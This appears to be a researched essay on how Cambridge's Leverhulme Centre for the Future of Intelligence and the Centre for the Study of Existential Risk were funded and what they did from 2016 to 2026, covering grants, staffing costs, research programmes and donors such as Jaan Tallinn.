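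A review partway through would matter more, because the trust could presumably still act if a centre was going badly. Under the 2018 terms each centre was to have "an appropriate mid-grant review". If CFI had one at the halfway point, it would have been in about 2021. Neither the trust's launch notice nor Ó hÉigeartaigh's announcement mentions a review, and he wrote that the centre "is funded for a full 10 years". The trust seems to see the money the same way, since when it chose three more centres in 2021, its accounts recorded the full £30 million as awarded that year. FLI, by contrast, had released Musk's money a year at a time.

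The spending rules explain why Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten postdoctoral researchers. If CFI had to spend at least three-quarters of its money on research staff, it would spend at least £750,000 a year on them. Ten researchers would cost £550,000 at FHI's 2014 figure of £55,000 for a researcher with only the essentials. The other £200,000 could pay for an executive director, research students and teaching cover. The rest of the budget, up to £250,000 a year, could pay for travel, events and everything else.

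According to Oxford's notice, the Leverhulme Trust "is not permitted to fund" infrastructure or overheads, so a host must provide the offices and any other support a centre needs. This seems to be a rule for the whole trust and not just for one competition, so it almost certainly covered CFI.

If overheads were in the same proportion as in the earlier example of a £100,000 post, £1 million a year of Leverhulme money would come with nearly £790,000 of overheads. The government's Charity Research Support Fund would now pay about £180,000 of that, leaving the universities to find roughly £600,000 a year, or £6 million over the life of the grant. The true figure for CFI was probably a good deal lower, since philosophers do not need laboratories and Berkeley is not in the British system, but Cambridge was clearly spending its own money to host the centre.

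The trust's current director, Anna Vignoles, accepts that there is a problem. In *Research funding requires research capacity*, she called for new thinking about how universities can maintain the facilities that research depends on.

Senior academics' time was another hidden cost. The University of Glasgow expects teaching cover for a third of the director's post for three years, which equals about one year's work in ten. The director's university has to provide the rest of the director's time, which Glasgow warns will be "a significant amount". Besides research students, Glasgow suggests that bidders offer administrators' time, cheap use of facilities and lower fees for some students from abroad. Partner universities should expect to contribute on a similar scale.

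Glasgow wrote this in August 2026, before the trust had published the round's rules, and based it on earlier calls, so it is weak evidence about a grant awarded in 2015. Replacement teaching was not new. Leverhulme Trust's *Newsletter May 2015* (2015) gave general guidance on budgeting for it under most of the trust's schemes, and Oxford's notice lists it among the staff costs that a centre may claim. The limit of a third for three years may be more recent.

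Of the trust's rules, the one about what happens after a grant ends mattered most for CFI's future. Under the 2018 terms, the trust encouraged centres to raise money from other funders during the grant and would "not normally" give a second grant to keep them going. Any centre that wanted to continue would have to arrange it with its university. Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to have understood this from the beginning, as he wrote in his announcement that the founders would try to "build longer-lasting funding on top of this".

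### Tallinn's gift and the money that followed

Tallinn's first gift to CSER came to almost $200,000, according to Popular Science. By the end of 2015, the Templeton World Charity Foundation had committed $2.7 million to CSER and the Leverhulme Trust had committed about $15 million to CFI. These commitments total $17.7 million, or nearly $90 for every dollar of Tallinn's first gift. That ratio makes seed funding look very effective, but it depends heavily on what it includes.

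The more reliable figure for the first gift is the £60,000 that Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in 2014, about $100,000 at the time, and using it doubles the return. But the Leverhulme grant went to a separate centre, not to CSER, and four universities shared it. The table below shows how much this affects the return. The middle row assumes, for illustration, that Cambridge kept a quarter of the Leverhulme money.

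| Later money counted | Per dollar, if Tallinn gave $200,000 | Per dollar, if Tallinn gave $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TWCF and all of Leverhulme ($17.7 million) | $89 | $177 |
| TWCF and a quarter of Leverhulme ($6.5 million) | $32 | $65 |
| TWCF only ($2.7 million) | $14 | $27 |

Others besides Tallinn contributed money or time. CSER said that Wage and Elenowitz's money would also go towards grant writing. If they gave the £24,000 that reached CSER by April 2014, counting it would reduce the figures in the last column by more than a quarter. FHI had contributed staff time, and Price and Rees had worked on the project for years without charging CSER.

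Even a perfect count would not show what Tallinn's money caused. For that, one would have to know what would have happened without it, and the two grants had several other causes. Rees had won the Templeton Prize before TWCF gave CSER anything. Price held a famous chair at Cambridge. The trust said it was not interested in prestige, but a university committee choosing its only bid might well have been, and the trust did ask whether the researchers were suitable. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and the Puerto Rico letter followed in January. In his announcement Ó hÉigeartaigh credited the "pioneering work" of FHI and FLI, and thanked Musk for having "helped massively boost this field". He did not mention Tallinn. (He was writing for FLI's website, and Musk was FLI's donor.)

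The result also depended on luck. In the spring of 2014, Tallinn's gift had still brought in no research money, because both of CSER's large applications had failed. The Leverhulme Trust then started a competition open to any subject, for reasons unrelated to CSER. Tallinn backed at least ten groups and projects in this way, so judging his method by the one that happened to be in Cambridge when £10 million became available would be misleading.

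His gift did help, however. It funded some of the time of the man who developed the winning proposal, and the meetings and earlier applications that prepared him to do it. Without CSER, Price might still have talked to Rees about AI, but probably no one in Cambridge would have had a bid ready within a few months of the launch.

For someone who wanted universities to study AI risk, the gift was a good bargain even if it raised the chance of the Leverhulme award only slightly. Suppose, using invented and rather low numbers, that a centre on the future of AI had a 5% chance of winning the £10 million without CSER and a 10% chance with it. The extra five percentage points would be worth £500,000 in expected funding, about eight times Tallinn's £60,000. If CSER had added only one percentage point, it would be worth £100,000, still more than the gift.

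The award did less for British research as a whole, because the trust had decided to spend the money before it knew that anyone would propose a centre on AI. If Price's bid had lost, another university's centre would probably have received the £10 million.

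## What CFI did with the money, 2016 to 2026

CFI opened on 19 October 2016, ten months after the University of Cambridge announced the award. Stephen Hawking gave the main speech, which appears in full in the university's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He said that people spend a lot of time studying history, "which, let's face it, is mostly the history of stupidity", and that studying the future of intelligence was a welcome change. He thought AI might end disease and poverty, but might also develop "a will of its own" that conflicted with people's.

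Margaret Boden, a pioneer of AI research who sat on CFI's advisory board, also spoke. She was more worried about what AI could not do, because its limitations would be dangerous if people used it uncritically. CFI went on to study both this danger and the one Hawking feared, machines that were too capable.

CFI planned seven projects for its first three years. The university named four: the science and value of future intelligence, responsible innovation and policy, the regulation of autonomous weapons, and trust and transparency. Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, led the trust and transparency project, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre* (2016). Kinds of Intelligence, which compares the minds of people, animals and machines, also dates from the centre's beginning.

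Huw Price later counted ten projects, including one on how to align AI reliably with human values. He wrote in the newsletter of the European Philosophy of Science Association that each project had an academic leader and that most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. Most also involved more than one university or an outside partner. He called the projects the "root structure" of a new research community, so they were partly a way to recruit people.

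### What £1 million a year paid for

The four universities have never published how they divided the £10 million, but job adverts show roughly what it could buy. Imperial College London (2024) advertised a research associate's post that the Leverhulme grant paid for directly. The University of Cambridge (2025) advertised for a research assistant at CFI, on a separate project. The table is based on the assumptions that pension and national insurance add a quarter to each salary, and that CFI spent £750,000 a year on research staff, the minimum under the trust's 2018 terms.

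| Post | Salary | Cost to the university | Posts for £750,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research associate, Imperial, 2024 | £46,593 to £54,630 | £58,000 to £68,000 | About 11 to 13 |
| Research assistant, Cambridge, 2025 | £33,002 to £35,608 | £41,000 to £45,000 | About 17 or 18 |

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's forecast of about ten postdoctoral posts was therefore realistic, but CFI grew larger. An undated staff list has ten research associates and research fellows and eight research assistants. It must be later than November 2023, because it includes a manager for the institute that CFI joined that month. At the salaries in the table, those 18 researchers would cost between £910,000 and £1.04 million a year. At that rate, they would have used up more or less the whole Leverhulme grant before CFI paid its senior research fellows, five teaching fellows or administrators. Some of the 18 may have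 worked part-time, and Cambridge probably pays associates less than Imperial does in London. Even so, CFI clearly had a good deal of other income by then.

CFI had ten years of funding but hired junior researchers on shorter contracts. In October 2016 it advertised for a postdoctoral researcher in human and nonhuman intelligence, for three years "in the first instance". Imperial's post in 2024 was for up to 18 months, and the Cambridge assistant's contract in 2025 could last less than a year. Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped that CFI would let talented people expect "lasting careers" in the field. The grant gave CFI's directors that kind of security, but its junior researchers had about as little as those elsewhere.

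### Stories about intelligent machines

In 2017 CFI and the Royal Society began to study how fiction, journalism and scientists portray AI. The project is one of CFI's best known, though it was not among the four that the university named in 2016. According to CFI, the subject matters because the way people talk about a new technology can affect how others develop, regulate and feel about it. The two organisations held workshops and published a report by seven authors. The Leverhulme grant paid three of them, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) paid another through a separate award.

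The researchers found three faults in the stories that English speakers in the West usually tell about AI. The stories concentrate on robots that look like people, which has little to do with the real technology. They represent only a narrow range of people. They also tend to be extreme, and this distorts debate about policy. (CFI had invited some of this itself, by opening with a speech about the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity.)

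The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) then paid for a larger study. Its *Global AI Narratives* lists a grant of $229,960 from December 2018 to July 2021, or about $86,000 a year, with Kanta Dihal of CFI as project director. Dihal was to study the stories people tell about AI in parts of the world that academics and policymakers had mostly ignored. She promised ten regional workshops, a report from each for local policymakers and journalists, and an academic book.

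Oxford University Press published the book, *Imagining AI*, which Dihal edited with Stephen Cave, CFI's director. Each of its 25 chapters deals with how one region or culture imagines intelligent machines. The contributors drew on ancient philosophy, science fiction and government policy. According to the publisher's description, the book's subjects include the differences between Chinese and American visions of AI, and "digital neo-colonialism".

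CFI dates the project from 2018 to 2022 and names two more funders, the Leverhulme Trust and the ethics unit of the AI company DeepMind. TWCF's funding was due to end in July 2021, so the other two presumably paid for the final months. FHI had found a researcher's salary between two grants one of the hardest things to fund. A centre with a ten-year grant could deal with such a gap much more easily.

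As a company that builds AI, DeepMind had an obvious interest in the subject and would have welcomed the conclusion that the public worries too much about humanoid robots. But CFI and the Royal Society had reached that conclusion in the earlier project, not through this grant. TWCF put the grant under "Big Questions", its heading for science and religion, whereas it had funded CSER under "Other Charitable Purposes". None of the promised outputs concerned religion, and TWCF's reason for the work was that public perceptions of AI affect how governments regulate it.

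The narratives research also led CFI to do more work on justice. CFI planned projects on the history of AI, on AI and gender, and on how AI can worsen or reduce racial injustice. It cited, among other examples, a Google tagging function that had labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. The German foundation Stiftung Mercator later funded Desirable Digitalisation, a joint programme with the University of Bonn on AI for "just and sustainable futures".

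With a centre grant, Price's colleagues could try out an idea with the Royal Society and, once it had worked, use the result to persuade TWCF and DeepMind to pay for more. A three-year project grant would have tied Price to the topics in his application.

### Tests borrowed from animal psychology

Kinds of Intelligence is the clearest case of a project that needed a long grant. In 2019 its researchers released the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI programs took the kinds of tests psychologists give to animals. Programs could already beat the best human players at chess and Go, but winning those games was very little evidence of whether they could do things that come easily to a crow or a chicken. Animal tests are useful because they do not depend on language and researchers can give the same test to an animal, a child and a machine.

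After the competition, CFI turned the test environment into a general research tool. In August 2024 the University of Cambridge was still hiring researchers to use it, for a project that treats the evolution of thinking as a series of major transitions. One of the researchers was to adapt theories about those transitions into artificial agents, or into tests for such agents. Philosopher Marta Halina's group at Cambridge ran the project with Macquarie University and the Australian National University.

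The work also attracted organisations with more practical interests. In 2023 CFI advertised a post on RECOG-AI, a project to build better measures of what AI systems can do and how general their abilities are. DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for the project. That spring CFI was also recruiting for a two-year project with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on how to translate AI test results into tasks people do at work. The consultancy Accenture took part in a similar project on the abilities employers need from staff. In 2025 Cambridge sought a research assistant to help develop a test of how well AI agents handle real data science tasks.

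In 2016 it would have been difficult to interest these organisations in a comparison of chickens and computer programs. By 2023 they all wanted reliable ways to measure AI, and CFI had a team that had worked on the problem for seven years. This was partly luck, but a team on a three-year grant from 2016 would have had to find new money in 2019, just after releasing the competition, when commercial demand was much weaker.

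DARPA's money is a little awkward for a centre that began with a project on regulating autonomous weapons. But the project DARPA funded, RECOG-AI, was about evaluation, and better tests would also help anyone who wanted to show that a military system was not ready to use.

### Did CFI keep to the long-term question?

The 2015 announcement of the award began with the possibility that machines might become far more intelligent than people. "What would this mean for us?" CSER asked in its version. The announcement also promised to explore opportunities and challenges "both short and long term", a promise so broad that it would be hard to break. When CFI opened, the University of Cambridge (2016) called it the first centre to examine both the risks and the benefits of AI in the short and long term.

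The projects gradually became programmes. CFI has described five of these programmes in a sentence each, and the last column of the table below is a judgement based on those descriptions.

| Programme | Subject | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of Intelligence | The nature of intelligence in machines, people and other animals | Any |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility | How to make the long-term development of AI safe and beneficial | Long term |
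| AI: Narratives and Justice | How culture affects AI, and what this does to diversity and justice | Mostly present |
| AI: Trust and Society | Fairness, accountability and democracy | Present |
| AI: Innovation & Praxis | Tools and methods for building beneficial AI | Present |

Only one of the five was explicitly about the long term. CFI shared it with CSER, and Ó hÉigeartaigh led it. According to the University of Cambridge, its researchers tried to work out which developments in AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects, recommend what to do about them, and get governments, companies and charities to act on the recommendations. They looked at malicious uses of AI, for example. Getting others to act on recommendations comes close to the policy-driven research that the Leverhulme Trust does not fund, so CSER was a convenient partner because it had other donors.

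Jess Whittlestone, who worked in both centres, led a project in this area that did not fit neatly into either period. She asked how AI that fell short of human ability might still have "extreme and long-lasting impacts on society", and what people could do about it now. The University of Cambridge said her first task was to develop a research agenda, which she expected to take six to twelve months. Her question was a good one because public argument about AI tended to divide between current problems, such as biased software, and distant ones, such as superintelligence. A very capable system short of superintelligence might do lasting damage that fitted neither group.

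Weller's cluster, by contrast, aimed to examine the effect of AI systems "on society today", according to the University of Cambridge. Its researchers studied how AI systems reach decisions, when people can trust them and when they are likely to fail. The cluster also had a project on politics and democracy.

On balance, CFI did move towards present harms. Ó hÉigeartaigh had told FLI's readers in 2015 that safe and beneficial AI would be at the centre's core. CFI's work also covered gender, drones and the design of apps, which would have disappointed anyone who expected it to study mostly superintelligence. The Leverhulme Trust had no reason to be disappointed. Its director, Vignoles, did not mention human survival when she listed fields to which the trust's centres had contributed, but she did include "ethical AI", presumably with CFI in mind, alongside wildfires and the origins of life.

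CFI had good reasons for the move besides fashion. Many problems that seemed distant in 2015 had arrived by 2023, and a centre that ignored them to concentrate on superintelligence would have looked odd. CSER, next door, already employed people to think about catastrophes. And the staff whom Price and Cave recruited from literature, history and design chose questions that their disciplines could answer.

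CFI continued to study stranger subjects. Some time after 2023, the University of Cambridge advertised for a researcher at CFI to study what people believe about whether AI systems are conscious and have moral status (*Postdoctoral Research Associate in Digital Minds*, undated). Few project funders would have paid for such a post in 2016.

### A shared institute at Cambridge

On 21 November 2023, Cambridge brought together CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. Cave became its director. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, which had hosted CFI since 2016.

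The three centres kept their names and their directors. Matthew Connelly, a historian who had arrived from Columbia University that summer, ran CSER. Anna Korhonen ran CHIA, whose researchers develop AI systems. In the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Korhonen gave the example of Aleesha Hamid, a doctoral student improving software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes. CFI and CSER had always relied on partners such as Imperial and Berkeley for much of their technical knowledge of AI, and the institute gave them colleagues at Cambridge who built AI systems.

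Cambridge described the institute as a "useful umbrella structure" that would make it easier for the centres to work together. It also helped with administration. CFI's staff list includes the institute's manager and coordinators for finance, research grants and postgraduate students. Small centres struggle to fund such posts from research grants.

Teaching was another reason to combine. CFI's master's course in AI ethics and society was entering its fourth year when the institute opened. Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI, said it attracted senior people from most of the big technology companies, along with lawyers, journalists, artists and staff from city councils and the National Health Service. CFI had also just launched an MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, and wanted to add a PhD programme.

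The Leverhulme award was mainly for research, and the two courses were teaching. But students pay fees every year, and a university does not close a popular course because a grant has ended. Teaching also needs staff who can commit to several years of students, so setting up a degree on a three-year grant would have been risky.

The Leverhulme Trust doesn't usually fund a centre twice, so CFI's survival depended on Cambridge. Three years before the money was due to run out, the university had given it a home that seemed permanent, shared administrators and a source of fees. No public statement about the institute mentions the end of the award, but Cave and his colleagues must have thought about it.

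### The end of the ten years

If the ten years ran from CFI's opening, the award ended in October 2026. There seems to be no public notice of the exact end date, an extension or a second grant. Imperial's advert fits an end in 2026, since a post of up to 18 months starting in summer 2024 would have finished by around the start of 2026. The Cambridge assistant's contract ran until 30 September 2026, but it was for a separate two-year project, so the date may be a coincidence. The trust may also have let CFI keep spending any leftover money after the ten years.

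CFI stayed open as that date approached. By July 2026 it had a new executive director, Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, a research organisation. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*, she also became a research professor. Cave remained CFI's academic director and took on a joint role leading the institute. Adams's appointment suggests that Cambridge expected CFI to continue.

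The Institute for Technology and Humanity still listed all three centres in summer 2026. It announced new projects in June and July, including one called AI for Social Good, and reported that CFI members were taking part in an EU scientific panel. In November CHIA signed a three-year agreement with a centre at the California Institute of Technology, with plans for joint research and student exchanges (CHIA, 2026).

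It is less clear who pays CFI's staff now. Its known sources of income besides Leverhulme are project grants, companies, student fees and gifts, and Cambridge may pay some of CFI's teachers from its own budget. The University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*, a list for its humanities and social science schools, includes projects at CSER and CHIA but nothing under CFI's name. The list is only a sample, and academics have to ask to be added, so CFI may have active grants that are not on it.

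In *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an undated University of Cambridge fundraising appeal, CFI also invites gifts from philanthropists and from companies that share its mission, and members of the public can set up a direct debit. CFI is in a much stronger position than CSER was in 2013, because it has students, publications and a permanent host. But short grants and gifts will not let its researchers change direction as easily as the Leverhulme money did, and more of its funders may be companies with an interest in AI.

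The Oxford spoke is the only part of CFI that has clearly gone. CFI still named Oxford as a partner when it advertised for an assistant on Desirable Digitalisation, but the later staff list and fundraising appeal mention only Imperial and Berkeley. Nick Bostrom had led the spoke from FHI, and Oxford's closure of FHI in 2024 is the most likely explanation.

### The Leverhulme Trust's later choices

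The trust has continued to fund research on AI, though at other universities. On 9 April 2025 it announced that the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, at Durham, would be one of three new centres, each receiving up to £10 million over ten years. The trust had encouraged bids led by the arts, humanities and social sciences but left the topic open. Of the other two centres, one studies slavery in war and the other studies how people might live in space.

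Louise Amoore, a political geographer who has written about the ethics of algorithms and the politics of borders, directs the Durham centre. Durham University's *Durham to launch Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life* (2025) says the centre's purpose is to investigate how algorithms influence the way people think and behave, "and even what it means to be human". The centre has partners in York, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and North Carolina.

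Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law at Edinburgh, leads its research on high-stakes decisions that people and algorithms make together, such as choosing targets in war. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Professor Nehal Bhuta to lead research cluster in £10 million Leverhulme Centre* (2025), he will recruit several postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students over the ten years. Other groups will study AI in employment and language learning.

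Durham's centre overlaps with CFI's work on justice and society far more than with the question about superintelligence that opened CFI's announcement. The Leverhulme Trust has tried to avoid funding centres that duplicate one another, so it may have considered that CFI's grant had only about 18 months left. It may also have decided that AI had become too large a subject for one centre. In the trust's report for 2024, its chairman, Alan Jope, wrote that debates about living with AI "surely need to consider perspectives from politics, sociology, economics and law".

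The trust will soon choose five more centres to mark its centenary, and has set aside £50 million for them. Vignoles told Times Higher Education that such research might take decades to benefit society or the economy, and that other funders now find it hard to wait that long. Each centre is supposed to support 40 to 50 academics on £1 million a year. That is £20,000 to £25,000 each, less than a research assistant's salary, so universities will have to go on paying most of them.

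The call opens in February 2027, and outline proposals are due in June. Cambridge could put forward another centre on AI, but only if it preferred that to every other idea in the university. Competition within universities has already begun. According to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, its academics had until 3 December 2026 to submit full internal applications, and a panel will choose between them in the last week of January, before the call opens.

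## CSER after its first grants, and the closure of FHI, 2018 to 2026

CSER never had a grant comparable to CFI's ten-year one. Jaan Tallinn's seed funding had paid for grant applications and the grants had paid for researchers, but both of CSER's large grants were due to end in the autumn of 2018. Most centres that start on seed money eventually face this problem. When a project grant ends, the centre still has its staff, its contacts and a subject that nobody expects to finish in three years, but to keep the same people it usually has to persuade a funder that they will do something new.

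It also has to do this early. A researcher whose contract ends in September will probably be looking for another job by the spring, so a grant that arrives in August may come too late.

### Money from inside Cambridge

The centre secured its first new funding in March 2018, with about six months to spare, when the trustees of the Isaac Newton Trust agreed to give £668,145 over five years towards CSER's salaries. Trinity College set up the trust in 1988 to support research and education at the university, according to the Charity Commission's *The Isaac Newton Trust*.

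The grant came to about £134,000 a year, which would pay for between two and three junior researchers at the £50,000 each assumed earlier for salary, pension and national insurance. The grant was small compared with CSER's earlier ones but very large for the trust, whose research grants have averaged about £54,000. The trustees approved thirteen other grants at the same meeting, which together came to less than CSER's.

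The Isaac Newton Trust's *Strategic Awards prior to 2019-20* explains that its trustees decided in 2015 that they had built up more unspent income than a charity could reasonably hold, and started a yearly competition for large awards. By luck, for the second time in four years, a trust with money to spend had opened a competition just when CSER's founders needed one. The founders also had good connections. Martin Rees had been Master of Trinity until 2012, and the trust had already made several awards to CRASSH, CSER's first host. There is no evidence that either fact affected the trust's decision about CSER.

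The trust required most of that meeting's winners to find matching money, usually from outside Cambridge. It has not confirmed that CSER was one of them or published the sum CSER had to find. According to the Isaac Newton Trust's current *Checklist of documentation for a complete application*, the trust hopes that other sources will cover at least half of a project's full cost in most cases. On that basis, CSER would have needed at least another £668,000, for a total budget of over £1.3 million.

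CSER did find matching money. In *Fundraising Success*, an undated announcement to supporters, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes thanked "generous philanthropists and foundations" for it, but did not say who had given how much. By then Rhodes had become CSER's executive director, while Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed on as co-director.

Under its *Guiding Principles*, the Isaac Newton Trust prefers to help projects get started, will not be anyone's main funder and commits funding for five years at most. Applicants for its largest awards must now explain how their project will support itself afterwards. The trust's *Strategic Research Project* gives CSER's grant as an example of "development funding". The grant was therefore something like a second, much larger round of seed funding for CSER.

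Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes wrote that the new money marked CSER's shift from a "'start-up' research group" to an established part of the university. That was a fair description of its reputation, but its funding was still temporary, like a start-up's, and was now due to run out in about 2024.

### TWCF's second grant

The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), which had paid for most of CSER's first researchers, also gave again. Its *A Science of Global Risk* lists a grant of $1,606,435 from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2022, with Rees as director in place of Huw Price. This was about $535,000 a year, compared with $915,000 a year under the first grant. The second grant started fourteen months after the listed end of the first, and the Isaac Newton Trust's money must have helped to keep people employed in between.

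The first project was about threats to the human species from its own technology. The second was about "global risks", meaning risks whose effects nobody can confine to one region or industry, such as pandemics, biodiversity loss and malicious uses of AI. This definition included risks far less severe than extinction. It also included natural disasters, and CSER hired volcano researchers.

Rees's team also made more specific promises than Price's team had in 2015. Price's team had offered TWCF a "preliminary model" for managing risks, along with papers, good practice and a larger research community. Rees's team divided its work into three strands: forecasting risks and modelling how they interact, writing practical policy proposals with other people, and finding more people to use the results. It promised papers, policy reports, media work and two books.

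TWCF now called the first project a "pilot", without explaining why. It had not used the word in its record of the first grant, and the project was unusually large for a pilot, since it lasted as long as the project that followed and cost 70% more. TWCF probably used the label to make the second grant look like the next step in a plan. When any centre's first grant ends, a funder that pays for the same team again can seem to be repeating itself, but it can avoid that impression if the first project was a successful pilot.

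CSER again called the project its "flagship" and again gave it a hypothesis, that protecting humanity's future requires a science of global risk that is rigorous, creative, open to diverse groups and able to produce usable policies. It is hard to imagine a result that would refute this hypothesis.

The individual studies were more practical. Lara Mani and colleagues in the Caribbean evaluated how officials had communicated with the public during the 2020–21 eruption of La Soufrière on St Vincent. Another team asked experts how failures in Britain's food system might lead to civil unrest, and a third worked out whether Iceland could grow enough spirulina, an edible alga, to help make northern Europe self-sufficient in protein. Some researchers studied AI, including its use in space and in advice to farmers, but very little of this work concerned machines that escape human control. Tallinn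 once called the other risks "gateway drugs" for AI, but by now many of CSER's researchers were content to keep working on those risks.

### Tallinn's later support

Since 2019 much of Tallinn's giving has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It calls itself a "virtual fund", because it mostly organises applications and assessments for donors, who then make the grants. It started with about $2 million from Tallinn, which came through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a Californian charity that supports university research groups.

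The SFF chooses recipients by the "S-process", short for "Simulation Process". A group of recommenders reads the applications. Each recommender estimates how much good the first dollars to each applicant would do, and how quickly the benefit would fall as the applicant received more. The donors decide how much to trust each recommender. Software then works out where the money would go if each recommender spent a share of it. Everyone can discuss the results and revise their estimates before the donors settle the final sums.

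In an invented example, Tallinn gives two recommenders $100,000 each to allocate. One thinks the first $60,000 to CSER would do more good than anything else on the list, and the other would give CSER nothing. CSER gets $60,000, though in a vote it might have got nothing. The system therefore favours applicants with one enthusiastic supporter over those everybody mildly likes.

Tallinn retains control of his giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2021) directed applicants to a statement of his priorities, and recommenders who want their advice followed have a reason to read it. But when Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, gives through this process, he has to let other people compare CSER with the other applicants.

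The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CSER modest support. It recommended $40,000 for CSER in the third quarter of 2019, $50,000 in the fourth, and $20,000 through BERI in the first half of 2020. In the first half of 2021 it recommended another $145,000 directly and $37,000 through BERI, which brought the total to $292,000, about three times Tallinn's original gift. In the same round, Tallinn gave $1 million to the research group of David Krueger, who worked on AI safety elsewhere in Cambridge.

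In 2024 he gave $280,000 to AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme CSER shares with CFI. This was about 1.5% of the $19 million he was expected to give in that round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The lists for 2025 and 2026 include no grant to CSER by name, but they cover only successful applicants, so CSER may not have applied.

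In 2011 Tallinn told Holden Karnofsky that he knew of two to five groups working on AI safety. The SFF's list for 2026 has more than 100 entries, including companies that test AI models, campaigns to pause AI development and several university laboratories. Tallinn had said that he gives more to groups that stay around and become productive, and CSER had done both. But he had most wanted Cambridge to make AI safety respectable, and by the 2020s the subject no longer depended on CSER for that, while a donor who cared mainly about AI could find many groups that worked only on AI.

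### CSER's income since 2018

CSER has not published yearly accounts, so its income has to be pieced together from separate awards. The largest award after TWCF's came from FLI, which Tallinn had also co-founded. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) lists a grant of $1 million. According to the grant summary, FLI's support over the previous year paid for a five-year post for CSER's next director, Matthew Connelly, whom CSER could not have hired without it. CSER had hoped to hire a full-time director as early as 2014.

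The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) records a much smaller grant of $6,917 for a research assistant to help Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin draw lessons from COVID-19.

| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Isaac Newton Trust | £668,145 over five years | Salaries |
| July to December 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $90,000 | General support |
| December 2019 to November 2022 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1,606,435 | A Science of Global Risk |
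| January to June 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20,000 | Joint work with BERI |
| January to June 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $182,000 | General support and joint work with BERI |
| May 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $6,917 | A research assistant |
| July 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $1,000,000 | The centre's work |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $280,000 | AI programme shared with CFI |

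The best records are for 2021. If CSER spent the two long grants evenly, it had about $535,000 from TWCF, $184,000 from the Isaac Newton Trust at that year's exchange rate, and $189,000 from the two smaller funders. The total, roughly $900,000, was almost exactly what TWCF alone had paid each year under its first grant. CSER now had four funders instead of one, each with its own application and end date.

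The true total was higher, because the matching donors are missing from this one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes also thanked three foundations (Blavatnik, Grantham and Hauser-Raspe), the investment firm Ahren Innovation Capital and a donor named Luke Ding, but gave no sums. Some posts had shared funding. According to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, written for its management board in 2019, a centre at Cambridge's business school helped to fund the post of Ellen Quigley, who studied how large investors could respond to climate change.

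Records are sparse after 2024. In April 2024, CSER reported that its researcher Alexandru Marcoci had won funding from Open Philanthropy to test AI agents on realistic tasks. The University of Cambridge lists two later awards to individual researchers. The Academy of Medical Sciences is funding Charlotte Hammer's work on outbreaks of infectious disease, and the Minderoo Foundation is funding Constantin Arnsheidt's study of the knock-on effects of lethal humidity. The amounts of all three awards are not public.

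CSaP's staff list, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, also lists Hammer as an assistant professor. At Cambridge, that job normally offers some prospect of permanence, which CSER's first researchers did not have. Connelly's five years run until the middle of 2028. CSER had therefore outlasted its first grants by eight years, but through successive awards and with no sign of an endowment.

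### What Cambridge claimed for CSER in 2021

Every few years the British government assesses research at each university and uses the results to distribute its general research grant. In the 2021 exercise, a quarter of the marks depended on "impact", the effect of research outside universities, which universities had to demonstrate in short case studies. Cambridge submitted CSER as one of its case studies in philosophy. The case study is noticeably promotional, because Cambridge wrote it to earn marks and money.

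One of Cambridge's main claims for CSER is that its researchers created the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers who want Parliament to take more account of people not yet born. Natalie Jones and colleagues had recommended such a group in a 2018 paper. Cambridge also says that CSER ran the group's office in its first year and advised on a draft Future Generations Bill that Lord Bird, the group's co-chair, was promoting.

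CSER had told its board something slightly different in 2019, when it said that Cambridge students "mentored by CSER researchers" had set up the group. The two versions are partly compatible, since Jones was a doctoral student with a link to CSER when she wrote the paper. But CSER gave the students more of the credit in 2019, before any marks were at stake. Either way, CSER deserves a good part of the credit, because the paper, the group's first office and several of its speakers came from there. The case offers little evidence that the group changed any law or budget.

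The other main claim concerns *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report that grew out of a workshop held by CSER and FHI. The report covers how criminals, governments and others might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda, and suggests that researchers should sometimes assess the risks of a result before publishing it. A House of Lords committee and a group led by two American government bodies cited the report, and these citations are easy to check.

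Cambridge goes further and says that OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results in early 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". Its evidence is a statement from an employee of the Partnership on AI, an industry body that was working with CSER on publication rules. OpenAI staff had helped write the 2018 report, so the company may have been following advice that was partly its own. The report probably made the delay easier to justify, but it is much harder to say that CSER caused it.

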